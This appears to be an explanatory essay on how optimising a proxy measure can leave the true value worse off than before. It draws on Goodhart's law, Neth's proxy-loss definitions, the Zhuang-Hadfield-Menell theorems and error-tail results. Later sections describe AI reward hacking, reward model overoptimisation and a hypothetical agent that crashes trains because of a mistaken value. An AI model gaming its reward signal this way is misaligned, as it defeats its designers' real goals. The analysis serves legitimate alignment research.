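# How optimising a proxy can leave the underlying values worse off than before

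## What does it mean to leave a value worse off than before?

A proxy is something measurable that people pursue in place of what they care about. Schools care about education and track test scores, governments care about welfare and track gross domestic product, and universities care about good research and count citations. Economists, philosophers and machine learning researchers have all studied how proxies go wrong. The usual complaint is that pursuing the proxy brings less of the real thing than people had hoped. Sometimes, though, the score rises while the thing it stands for ends up lower than where it began. Whether an outcome counts as this kind of loss or only as a disappointment depends on what we compare it with.

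### Values and their stand-ins

If a town wants its children to be well educated, the true value (or true utility) is whatever the town actually cares about, such as children reading with understanding, reasoning soundly and staying curious. Nobody could complete this list, let alone say how much curiosity is worth a given amount of arithmetic. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth represents true value as a function that assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is, but he does not assume that anyone can write the function down or use it to make decisions. The value may be moral, aesthetic or a matter of self-interest. Two towns may also value different things, in which case an outcome that is bad by one town's true value can be good by the other's.

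The town's proxy is a standard test. Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can differ from the true value. The test may measure some of what matters but omit other things, such as curiosity. It may measure everything that matters but weight those things wrongly. Or it may measure something nobody values for its own sake, such as hours spent at a desk, because it usually accompanies learning.

Some gap of this kind is unavoidable. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that a measure has to be ready in time and within a budget. A test can hold only so many questions. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept a paper, but that information doesn't exist yet. *Building less-flawed metrics* adds that people collect whatever is easy to collect. One of its examples is the h-index, a score for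 scientists based on how often others cite their papers. The physicist J. E. Hirsch recommended it partly because anyone could compute it from an existing database.

Optimisation is any process that searches for or selects states that score higher on some measure. A head teacher who tries three timetables and keeps the one with the best results is optimising, and so is a ministry that closes the schools with the lowest scores. Optimisation can also happen without anyone intending it. If parents move their children to schools with high scores and funding follows the pupils, the town's schools drift towards whatever raises scores. *Proxyeconomics* claims that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. A test that determines which schools keep their pupils will therefore become a target even if the town never declares it one.

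### Goodhart's law

The best-known observation about proxies comes from central banking. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, the economist Charles Goodhart described the experience that followed as troublesome and at times unhappy. His later *Goodhart's law* (2018) explains that central banks in several countries wanted to control inflation and, as a more immediate target, aimed at a monetary aggregate, a total such as cash plus bank deposits. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income in money terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down.

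At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Other people turned it into a law, and most of them now use the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

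Read strictly, both versions concern only the measure. If every school in the town coaches for the test until the scores carry no information about education, Goodhart's law has held, but the children may be learning just as much as before. The claim that the education itself gets worse goes further. Strathern came close to making it when she wrote about the spread of audit in British universities. The abstract of *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) describes audit as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formally distinguish a weak law, where pushing the measure further is useless to the goal, from a strong law, where it is harmful.

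Calling the pursuit of a proxy "harmful" leaves open whether the true value ends up lower than it started. Under the testing regime, education might improve for some years, peak and then decline, yet still be better than when the regime began. Neth uses the term "proxy failure" for the general pattern, in which pursuing the proxy eventually makes the true value fall, whether or not it falls below its starting level.

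### Four comparisons

We can rate the town's education on a made-up scale, where 100 is the best the town could reach with the money and people it has, 0 is the value of having no schooling at all, and negative numbers are worse than no schooling. Education now stands at 60. The town sets out to raise test scores, and the scores go up. Where on the scale does education end up?

Suppose it ends at 80. The town has gained 20 points, though it could have gained 40. That shortfall is real, but it gives the town no reason to wish it had never used the test.

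Now suppose it ends at 45, perhaps because teachers gave up science and reading for pleasure to make room for drill. The town is 15 points worse off than before and would have done better to change nothing. Its schools are still worth having, since 45 is well above zero.

An outcome of minus 50 is worse than nothing. This is hard to picture for schooling, but children might leave school with false beliefs and a lasting hatred of books. At 45 the town should want its old schools back, but at minus 50 it would gain even by closing its schools without replacing them.

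The lowest level that anyone could reach is lower still, say minus 100. Carelessness can push education a long way down, but a careless town is not trying to reach the lowest level. An enemy who wants to hurt the town as much as possible would try to reach it, using the same kind of search as someone who wants to help the town, but minimising the value instead of maximising it.

Neth gives exact definitions for two of these comparisons. Write u for true value, "end" for the state that maximises the proxy, "best" for the best reachable state and "start" for the status quo. Then:

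ideal proxy loss = u(best) − u(end)

actual proxy loss = u(start) − u(end)

For the outcome of 80, the ideal loss is 20 and the actual loss is -20, meaning a gain of 20. For the outcome of 45, the ideal loss is 55 and the actual loss is 15. The actual loss cannot exceed the ideal loss, because the status quo is one of the reachable states.

An ideal loss on its own is weak evidence against a proxy, because finding out what really matters and measuring it takes resources. If those resources were worth 30 points, the town would net 70 by pursuing true education directly, but 80 by pursuing test scores. Neth's rule is that using the resources makes sense only when they are worth no more than the ideal loss, which here is 20 points. An actual loss is harder to excuse, because the town would have done better by doing nothing, which requires no better measure.

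To judge that 45 is worse than 60, we only need the numbers to rank the two states. To judge how large the loss is and weigh it against a cost, we need a scale on which the differences between numbers are also meaningful. So someone who doubts that anyone can quantify education can still consistently believe that a reform left it worse than before.

Whether optimising a proxy leaves value worse off than before can depend on the starting point alone, as an example from Neth shows. True value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y). Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can go below zero. The highest reachable total is about 6.64, with both at about 3.32. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure and someone maximises happiness alone. Because beauty competes for the same resources, it drops to zero, while happiness rises to about 4.25, which is then the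 total value. A world that began with 3 of each falls from 6 to about 4.25, while a world that began with 2 of each rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though the proxy and the final state are the same in both.

### Before the effort, or without it

The baseline is the level of true value with which we compare an outcome. For "worse than before", the obvious baseline is the level before the effort began. Another candidate is the level that would have come about without the effort. The two agree only if nothing else is changing. That is true in Neth's examples, where only optimisation moves the world from one state to another, but in a town other things change too.

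Say that the town's main employer closes while the testing programme is under way, and families and teachers start to leave. Without the programme education would have sunk from 60 to 40. With it, education sinks to 45. The town is 15 points worse off than before, and the programme did 5 points of good. Or say that a generation of excellent teachers happens to arrive. Education would have risen to 75 by itself, and with the programme it rises to 70. Everyone sees a gain of 10 and congratulates the programme, which did 5 points of damage. The general relation is simple arithmetic:

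after − before = (after − without) + (without − before)

The first bracket is the effect of the effort, and the second is the effect of everything else that happened. For the closing employer, the sum is −15 = 5 − 20, and for the new teachers it is 10 = −5 + 15. Only the first bracket measures whether pursuing the proxy did harm, so "without the effort" is the fair test whenever the world is changing anyway, as it nearly always is outside of models.

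Nobody observes the level a value would have reached without the effort, so one has to estimate it, usually from similar cases where the effort was absent. Goodhart's evidence relies on such a comparison. The years 1973 and 1974 had brought an oil shock, a sharp rise in inflation, a property boom and bust and wildly varying interest rates. He granted that these might have weakened the old monetary relations anyway, so a comparison with earlier years would have proved little. But the breakdown seemed to him most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. The other aggregates went through the same upheavals, so they give a rough idea of what would have happened without the targeting.

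The comparison gives only a rough idea. Each country had picked the aggregate with the best record, and the best record among several is usually partly luck, which tends not to last. The chosen aggregates would therefore probably have disappointed somewhat even if no central bank had targeted them. The comparison also covers only the link between the aggregate and inflation. The breakdown of that link doesn't show whether inflation itself ended up higher than it would have been.

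"Without the effort" can be ambiguous too. If the town had not spent its money on testing, it might have saved the money or hired tutors. The programme may look good compared with saving the money but bad compared with hiring tutors. Anyone who claims that an effort left things worse should be able to say which alternative they are comparing it with and at what date. The date matters because the same programme can have a result of 80 after three years and 45 after ten.

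### What does the damage

The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the word "pessimisation" for achieving the opposite of a goal rather than merely failing to reach it. Enemies may do this on purpose, other people may do it with help that the goal's supporters gave them, or the supporters may do it themselves. *Pessimization is just ordinary failure*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the word is useful, arguing that most of what it describes among activist movements is ordinary failure.

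A bad result of this kind can come about in quite different ways. *Building less-flawed metrics* traces the failures of metrics to four causes: unsuitable data, imperfect correlation with the goal, correlations that people misuse in ways that create perverse incentives, and confusion about what the goal was in the first place. Those causes concern the choice and use of a measure. A value can also suffer through people who never gave the measure a thought. Sorted by what does the damage, the main mechanisms are:

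- The measure. It omits something that matters or contains errors, and hard enough pressure leads to states where the omission or the error is large. The town's schools drop music because the test has no music in it.
- The people who respond to it. Teachers coach and pupils memorise, since that is what now pays. Goodhart adds that the authorities have their own reason to change their behaviour, or to overlook manipulation, so that they can claim to have met the target.
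- Rivals. Two neighbouring towns each spend more on coaching so as not to fall behind the other. Each acts sensibly by its own lights, and both end up with worse schools than if neither had started.
- Enemies. Somebody damages the schools because the damage itself is useful to them, as revenge or to make a threat believable.
- The value's own champions. A campaign for better schools comes to depend on there being bad ones, and resists a remedy that would put it out of business.

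## Why does a measure that leaves something out tend to destroy it?

The town's schools dropped music because the test didn't cover it. This can happen even if nobody dislikes music, because an hour of singing takes up an hour that could go to arithmetic, and only arithmetic raises the score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this trade-off mathematically to find out how far the cuts go and when they do more harm than good. In their model, a person gives a robot instructions, but the mathematics applies to any optimiser, and Neth uses the same model to think about test scores, publication counts and gross domestic product.

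### Features, a budget and floors

In this model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that affects true utility. For the town, the features might be reading, arithmetic, music and curiosity. True utility rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.

A state is reachable only if it stays within a fixed resource limit and keeps every feature at or above its lower bound, or floor. Increasing any feature always uses more resources.

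The proxy rises with each of the features it depends on, and the rest are the unmentioned features. Starting from the status quo, the optimiser moves the world through reachable states until the proxy is as high as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about the route, so their results hold for any optimiser that eventually reaches this maximum, whether or not it does so efficiently.

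The paper's example is a website that ranks posts or videos for its users. The designers care about four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100 because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the proxy.

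Suppose each feature has a floor of zero, and the site starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The squares add up to 80, which leaves room below the limit of 100. Say the ranking algorithm uses up this room first and then gives up diversity and well-being in equal steps. The total climbs to 20, with 5 of everything, which is the best the site can reach. But revenue and engagement together are then only at 10 and can still rise to about 14.1, so the algorithm carries on. At the end, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at zero, and the total is about 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual fall of this kind whichever two of the four features they put in the proxy.

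### Why the unmentioned features end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles down at all, it does so with every unmentioned feature at its floor. Suppose the schools have reached the highest possible score while music is still a little above its floor. They could cut music very slightly without changing the score, since the score doesn't depend on music, and this would save money, since every feature costs something. Costs change without sudden jumps, so the saving would pay for some small increase in arithmetic, which would raise the score. This contradicts the assumption that the score was already the highest possible, so music must be at its floor. The same argument works for any other unmentioned feature.

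The swap raises the score however much the town values music and however small the improvement in arithmetic. The proof never uses the true utility function, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that nobody values for its own sake, such as hours spent at a desk.

The proof depends heavily on its cost function, which assumes that having more of anything always takes more resources. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that a casual reader could miss how much depends on this assumption. If curious children learn to read in fewer lessons, for example, a school that cares only about reading scores has a good reason to encourage curiosity. Cutting curiosity would then free no resources, so the proof would fail at its first step.

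The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* makes a related distinction using the old story of a Soviet nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Buying more machines affects only the number, so the number is a good proxy for decisions about machines. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, and a smaller mould produces more nails but worse ones. The proxy does damage only through choices like the second, where improving the measured feature makes another worse.

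The model also lets the optimiser set each feature separately, as long as the total stays within budget. A head teacher can't do that, because she chooses among timetables, and each timetable changes many features at once. If the timetables that improve reading also improve concentration, concentration is safe even though nobody tests it. But this depends on how many timetables she can choose from. With three, she may have no way of raising the score at the expense of concentration, but with three thousand she may well find one.

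### When does it matter that a feature is at its floor?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that a state with every unmentioned feature at its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". In Neth's example, the features are x and y, true utility is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and neither feature can go below zero. The proxy is y alone. Maximising it drives x to zero and y to 5, for a true utility of 10, the maximum possible. Giving up all the x is optimal here because a unit of y uses as much of the limit of 5 as a unit of x and is worth twice as much.

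To show that a state at the floor is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the floors, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have true utility of at least r must form a compact set, whatever the value of r. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity. So the condition means, roughly, that if you keep going in any direction, you will eventually either exceed the cost limit or drop below r.

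The x + 2y example violates compactness because, without floors, one could keep swapping x for y forever, and each swap would make things better. Compactness tends to hold when each swap is less worthwhile than the last, either because each extra unit of a feature adds less value or because it takes more resources to produce. Most things people care about seem to be like this.

By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, Compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level r, however low, maximising the proxy brings true utility down to r or below, *provided that the floor of an unmentioned feature is low enough*. The main half of the proof reuses the earlier trick. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states worth at least r, one has the highest proxy score. Reducing an unmentioned feature slightly in that state makes room for a little more of a measured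 one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least r. If the floor is low enough to permit this step, an optimiser that reaches the highest score must therefore end up in a state worth less than r.

In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim more than their theorem proves. They write that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy from any initial state eventually leaves the person "arbitrarily worse off". The theorem shows that for any level of utility, there is a floor on the features low enough for optimisation to push utility below that level. If the floors are already fixed, utility cannot fall below its value when every feature is at its floor, and that value may not be very low. The NeurIPS referee restated the theorem as saying that moving arbitrarily far must do arbitrarily great harm unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing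 such harm, which makes it sound close to a tautology.

### Happiness and beauty, step by step

Neth describes a world of happiness (x) and beauty (y), where 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The example shows how much the outcome depends on the lowest level each value can reach. The best outcome splits the budget equally, so 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10 and the total, x + y, is about 6.64. Maximising happiness alone puts beauty at its minimum of zero. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 of the budget for happiness, and the total is about 4.25.

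Now start from 3 of each and suppose the optimiser uses the spare resources before it begins to sacrifice beauty. The world passes through these states:

| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Utility goes up at first, but each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. The first adds about 0.42, the next 0.17, and the last 0.08. An optimiser that counts only happiness treats each of these trades as a gain because it ignores the lost beauty.

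If the world starts with 2 of happiness and 2 of beauty, for a value of 4, it has more spare resources. Spending them on happiness raises happiness to 4 and leaves beauty at 2, for a value of 6. The world then follows the same downward path to a value of 4.25.

The two kinds of proxy loss separate these cases:

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Value at the end | 4.25 | 4.25 |
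| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The ideal loss is the same in both columns because the starting point doesn't enter into it.

Compactness holds throughout this example. Neither feature can exceed about 4.32, since 2 to the power of 4.32 already uses up the whole 20. So if the total is to be at least r, neither feature can fall below r − 4.32, and the set of such states is bounded. Yet the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. This is Neth's first complaint, that Compactness is too weak to explain why pursuing a proxy makes things worse. The world may end up better off only because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could drop to −0.27, the gain would turn into a loss. For the total to fall to −100, the floor under beauty would have to be about −104.3. In this world, then, "arbitrarily worse off" means only that the total can fall as low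 as we like if we set the floor low enough.

Neth's other complaint is that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose nothing could ever be worth less than zero. Then all affordable states are worth at least zero, and without the floors they extend forever towards less and less beauty, so the set isn't compact. But things can surely get worse even if there is a limit to how bad they can be. Neth takes the same world and puts x + y through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), so that utility always lies between 0 and 1. The state (3, 3) is now worth about 0.9975 and the final state about 0.986. This changes only the numerical scale, so the ranking of states is the same and the optimiser still ends up in the corner with no beauty, but Compactness fails.

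Many philosophers and economists prefer bounded utilities because unbounded ones cause problems in choices under uncertainty. A condition that excludes bounded utilities is therefore an awkward basis for a general warning.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth offers two replacements. Both keep the first theorem, that features the proxy leaves out end at their minimum values, and add a premise about why that would be bad.

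Minimal Balance holds when, in every reachable state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. This means that the best use of the resources spends something on what the proxy leaves out. The optimiser spends nothing on those features beyond the floor, so the state it reaches cannot be the best one, and the ideal proxy loss is positive. Neth supports the premise by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. It would be odd if, under the best bargain, none of the absent people received anything.

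That shows only that the outcome is worse than it could have been. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance because the best state has 3.32 of beauty. This holds whether the world starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2), since the condition doesn't depend on the starting point. Minimal Balance therefore can't establish whether optimising the proxy leaves the world worse or better off than before.

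Actual Balance does refer to the start. It holds when there is some unmentioned feature that

- is above its floor in the status quo, and
- is important enough that every reachable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the status quo.

The optimiser drives the feature to its floor, so if every state with the feature at its floor is worse than the status quo, the optimiser leaves things worse than before. The highest value anyone can reach without beauty is 4.25, so the condition holds when starting from (3, 3), which has a value of 6, but not from (2, 2), which has a value of 4.

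Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. The best reachable state is at least as good as the status quo, so it can't be a state where the important feature is at its minimum. The reverse does not hold, as the start at (2, 2) shows.

Neth's conditions also require less numerical information about utility. Rescaling utility can be enough to make compactness fail, as with the S-shaped curve. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from worse to better, and the ranking can have some gaps. Minimal Balance needs only the set of best states.

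Actual Balance arguably comes very close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. If the proxy pushes a feature to its floor, and any state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one, it follows almost immediately that optimising the proxy makes things worse. The premise is still useful because it turns a vague worry into a question we can ask about a particular case. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Could any number of papers make up for their having no significance? If not, and if the department's current papers have some significance, then Actual Balance holds and the department should expect to end up worse off.

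### What the model leaves out

All these results concern where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there, and things may go well along the way. In the table above, happiness rises by 1.25 in total, and the world becomes worse than it was at the start only after the first 1.0 of that rise. Stopping before that point would do no net harm, and stopping early enough would do some good. Neth admits that without further assumptions about the process, one can't say how soon the trouble begins.

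The optimiser may also lack the power to push an omitted feature all the way to its minimum. Other people and events affect the features too, so a ministry that controls only the timetable might never reduce curiosity to its lowest level. Neth mentions this as a possible safeguard, but not one to count on.

The theorems assume that the proxy stays the same. They no longer apply if someone revises it whenever things start to go wrong, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under strong assumptions such revisions can lead to the best state. The model also leaves out people's responses to the proxy, such as teachers coaching pupils for the test or rival schools trying to get ahead. This makes the argument stronger in one respect, since it shows that a measure can do damage even when everyone is honest. But the model can't be used to estimate how much damage to expect when people are dishonest.

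The model also leaves out uncertainty, since the optimiser always knows what each step will bring about. Neth suggests reading each feature as an expected amount. The theorems then carry over, but this ignores anyone who cares about how the features vary together. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) is more ambitious and treats both the designer's true preferences and the workings of the environment as uncertain. It also includes a baseline, called the contemporary value, which is the best result one can expect from behaviour chosen without any information about the environment or what the designer wants. In the paper, this represents the value of the designer's starting point, before anyone has deployed an AI system. In its example of software that runs an energy grid, the baseline is the value of the grid as people manage it today.

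Marklund and colleagues compare this with skilfully maximising an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be much worse. A robot that moves at random falls over, while a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between these two levels, and they give conditions under which a capable enough agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause one unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true goal. Under the same conditions, an agent with the right degree of limitation does valuable work. This agrees with the table, where moderate pressure on happiness helps and extreme pressure hurts. But they also assume that almost every possible outcome is worth close to nothing and that the current world is worth much more.

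The model also considers only proxies that omit something, not those that include every feature but weight them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up Neth's suggestion to study these as well. They found a condition under which a proxy that depends on every feature can still be catastrophic, meaning that strong enough optimisation takes the true value down to its lowest possible level. Their simplest model has no features, only a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. For example, an agent that controls two railway switches can produce four states. People give the three safe states values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and give 0 to the one where two trains collide. The agent gives the safe states the same values but gives the collision a 1, so it will crash the trains.

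Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect and the agent may be wrong about even one state, some permissible set of values is catastrophic. Utilities are bounded here, so the result avoids Neth's objection to Compactness. However, it shows only that catastrophe is possible, not how likely it is. The single error has to rank the worst state as the best. An error that only overrated a slow route would have made the trains late rather than caused a catastrophe.

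### Is the status quo balanced?

Neth's argument that optimising a proxy can leave the underlying values worse off than before depends on the status quo already being somewhat balanced. He appeals to Chesterton's fence, the principle that you should not tear down a fence before finding out why it was put up. If the world is the way it is for a reason, then radical changes by people who can't measure everything that matters are likely to lose something. This is a reasonable general presumption, but we can't use it to tell which cases are balanced.

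A better explanation, suggested in *Constructing Goodhart*, is that most real systems start near a Pareto-optimal state, in which no feature can improve without another getting worse. A nail factory picked at random from all possible nail factories would be as likely to have moulds that are too big as too small. If they were too big, a push for more nails would shrink them and improve both the number of nails and their size. Real factories are seldom like that, because people usually agree to changes that improve one thing and harm nothing else, so most of the easy improvements have already been made. The remaining changes are trade-offs, which the sales and quality departments settle by arguing, and any gain in the proxy has to make something else worse.

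*Constructing Goodhart* notes that optimising a proxy need not cause a net loss straight away. A factory of perfectionists may be making far too few nails, in which case a push for numbers would help. In the world of happiness and beauty, suppose a unit of happiness is worth twice as much as a unit of beauty, and the world starts with 4.25 units of beauty and no happiness. This start is Pareto-optimal because no resources are idle, and its total value is 4.25. Maximising happiness alone eliminates beauty but doubles the total value to 8.5. For an immediate net loss, people must already have removed the obvious waste and struck a tolerable balance among competing values. An argument between departments may or may not achieve that balance.

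Much also depends on whether one feature can make up for another. When true utility is a simple sum, enough happiness can compensate for any loss of beauty. If the limit of 20 rose to 65, happiness alone could reach 6, and a world that started at (3, 3) would break even after losing all its beauty, though it would still be far short of the best reachable total, by then about 10. If true utility were x times y instead, no amount of happiness could compensate for the absence of beauty, and worlds that started at (2, 2) and (3, 3) would both lose everything. Actual Balance is therefore most plausible where the other features aren't worth having without the neglected one, as with significance in a research paper.

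The claim that a measure tends to destroy what it leaves out is least plausible after long neglect or a disaster, when nearly everything is in short supply and some resources are unused. A relief agency that counts only the meals it hands out will neglect a great deal, but it will probably still leave people better off than it found them. Optimising a measure also can't reduce something that is already at its minimum. For example, a school that never taught music can't drop it because a test leaves it out.

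## When does error in a measure turn effort into harm?

A measure can cover everything that matters and still be wrong. Two equally good schools may get different test scores because one had flu in exam week and the other happened to have practised the topic that came up. The simplest way to write this is

measure = goal + error

or M = G + ξ, where G is the true value of an option, M is its score, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the gap between them. Optimising then means keeping only the options whose score reaches some threshold, and optimising harder means raising the threshold. Suppose a ministry looks for schools with very high scores, picks one of them, and makes every other school copy it. Whether education ends up worse than before depends mostly on how the error is related to the goal.

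### Four ways for a measure and a goal to part

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal.

In regressional Goodhart, anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that the goal is still higher among the selected options than it would otherwise be.

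In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur only under conditions unlike those in which people first observed the link between the score and the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can handle, so the relation between measured wind and damage changes above that speed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar change in AI training, where high scores go with real quality early on, but superficial features dominate the score once training reaches unfamiliar conditions.

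Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a correlation and the action itself breaks it. For example, a teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the less obvious example of answer length. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding a poor answer doesn't improve it.

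Adversarial Goodhart involves other people who have goals of their own and adjust what they do to the measure.

Only regressional error gives any assurance that selecting on a measure helps on average. With the other kinds, selection can advance the goal, set it back or have no effect on it. For example, a teacher who alters grades harms learning only through the time she wastes.

### Why unrelated error cannot push the average below its start

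Suppose half the country's schools provide an education worth 50 and half provide one worth 70, so the average is 60. Each school's score equals the true value of its education, except that one in a hundred schools of each kind gets 100 extra points by chance.

If the ministry sets the threshold at 60, all the good schools pass, along with one in a hundred of the poor ones, and the average among those that pass is about 69.8. If it raises the threshold to 120, only schools with the freak bonus pass. Half of these are good and half are poor, so the average is back at 60. Raising the threshold eliminates the whole gain, but the ministry does no worse than if it had picked a school at random.

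It could never do worse than that, because a school of quality g passes a threshold m when its error is at least m − g. The better the school, the less luck it needs. If luck has the same distribution for every school, good schools pass at least as often as poor ones at any threshold. So selection either shifts the mixture towards good schools or leaves it alone. In symbols, let p(g) be the probability that the error is at least m − g. The average goal among the options that pass is

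E[G · p(G)] / E[p(G)]

which is never below E[G], the average over all options, because p never falls as g rises. This argument uses nothing about the shape of the error's distribution, only that it is the same for every value of the goal.

Now suppose that only poor schools get the bonus, and one in fifty of them does, so the bonus is as common as before across the country. At a threshold of 60 the scores still look very useful, since the average among the schools that pass is about 69.6. But at 120 only poor schools pass, and the average is 50, so the ministry would have done better to pick a school at random.

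In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth found it surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising something close to what you want gives worse results than not optimising at all. Adding random noise to the goal doesn't work, because the highest scores tend to occur where the noise and the goal are both high. He turned instead to the nail factory, whose unmentioned features are one source of error that depends on the goal. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, a proxy that counts only happiness has an error equal to minus the amount of beauty, so the error is highest, at zero, where beauty has vanished.

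The independence argument compares the outcome with the average of the available options, which may be worse than the status quo. If every school already provided an education worth 70, a ministry that chose a new model from the original mixture at a threshold of 120 could expect to end up at 60, even though the error is independent of the goal. This matters little when the options are small changes to a timetable, because a typical one is about as good as today's, but it matters a great deal when they include every possible way of rearranging a society, because most of those would presumably be ruinous.

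### How the gains run out

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how the average value of the goal changes as the threshold rises, under several kinds of error. The results depend on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. This happens extremely fast under a normal distribution, while extreme errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law.

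We can see why the tail matters by asking how many times as often an option worth 1 passes as an option worth 0. The normal errors here have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the chance that a power-law error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^2.5.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
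| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

When errors are normally distributed, the better option's advantage grows with the threshold. If the goal is also normally distributed, the average goal value of the selected options rises without limit as the threshold rises. When the error's standard deviation is half the goal's, an option that scores 5 is worth 4 on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks to zero, but very slowly. By their rule of thumb, if the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the score remains a useful guide until one selects about one option in 5 billion trillion.

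Under exponential errors, the advantage stays the same however high the threshold goes, so raising the threshold eventually stops improving the average goal. For a goal that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average before selection is 0.5. If the typical error is as large as the goal's whole range, the average rises with the threshold until it levels off at about 0.58. If the typical error is a tenth of that range, it levels off at about 0.90.

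Under power-law errors, the advantage disappears. An option can score 1,000 only if its error is enormous, and having a true value of 1 rather than 0 barely improves its chances of reaching that score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the average goal rises at first and then drops sharply. They call this a strong Goodhart's law because, among the top scorers, a higher score goes with a lower goal. But the average falls only as far as its starting value of 0.5.

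They draw alarming advice from this case. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, one should select no more narrowly than the top 49%, and with a correlation of 0.99, no more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But these limits mark roughly where the gains start to shrink. Someone who ignores them loses some or all of the improvement but still does no worse than a random choice.

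If the goal and the error are both heavy-tailed, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. When the goal does, the score becomes an excellent guide to it at the extremes. When the error does, the gains eventually disappear, though this can require very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the reversal began only when the selection had narrowed to about one option in four million.

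They also report numerical results for log-normal errors, in which the average goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The average must eventually return to 0.5, because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed enough for the better option's advantage to vanish at high thresholds.

The same mathematics applies to AI systems. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical forum post, gives conditions under which strong selection fails and others under which it succeeds. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply the idea to language models trained on a learned estimate of what people prefer. They prove that when the estimate has heavy-tailed errors, some trained models can reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base model. The "catastrophic" loss here is only the loss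 of all improvement over the base model. Kwa and colleagues also measured the errors of existing reward models, which supply the scores, and found them consistent with light tails.

### Errors that are worst where the goal is worst

When the error depends on the goal, assumptions that seem sufficient for a good outcome often aren't, as Kwa and colleagues warn in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

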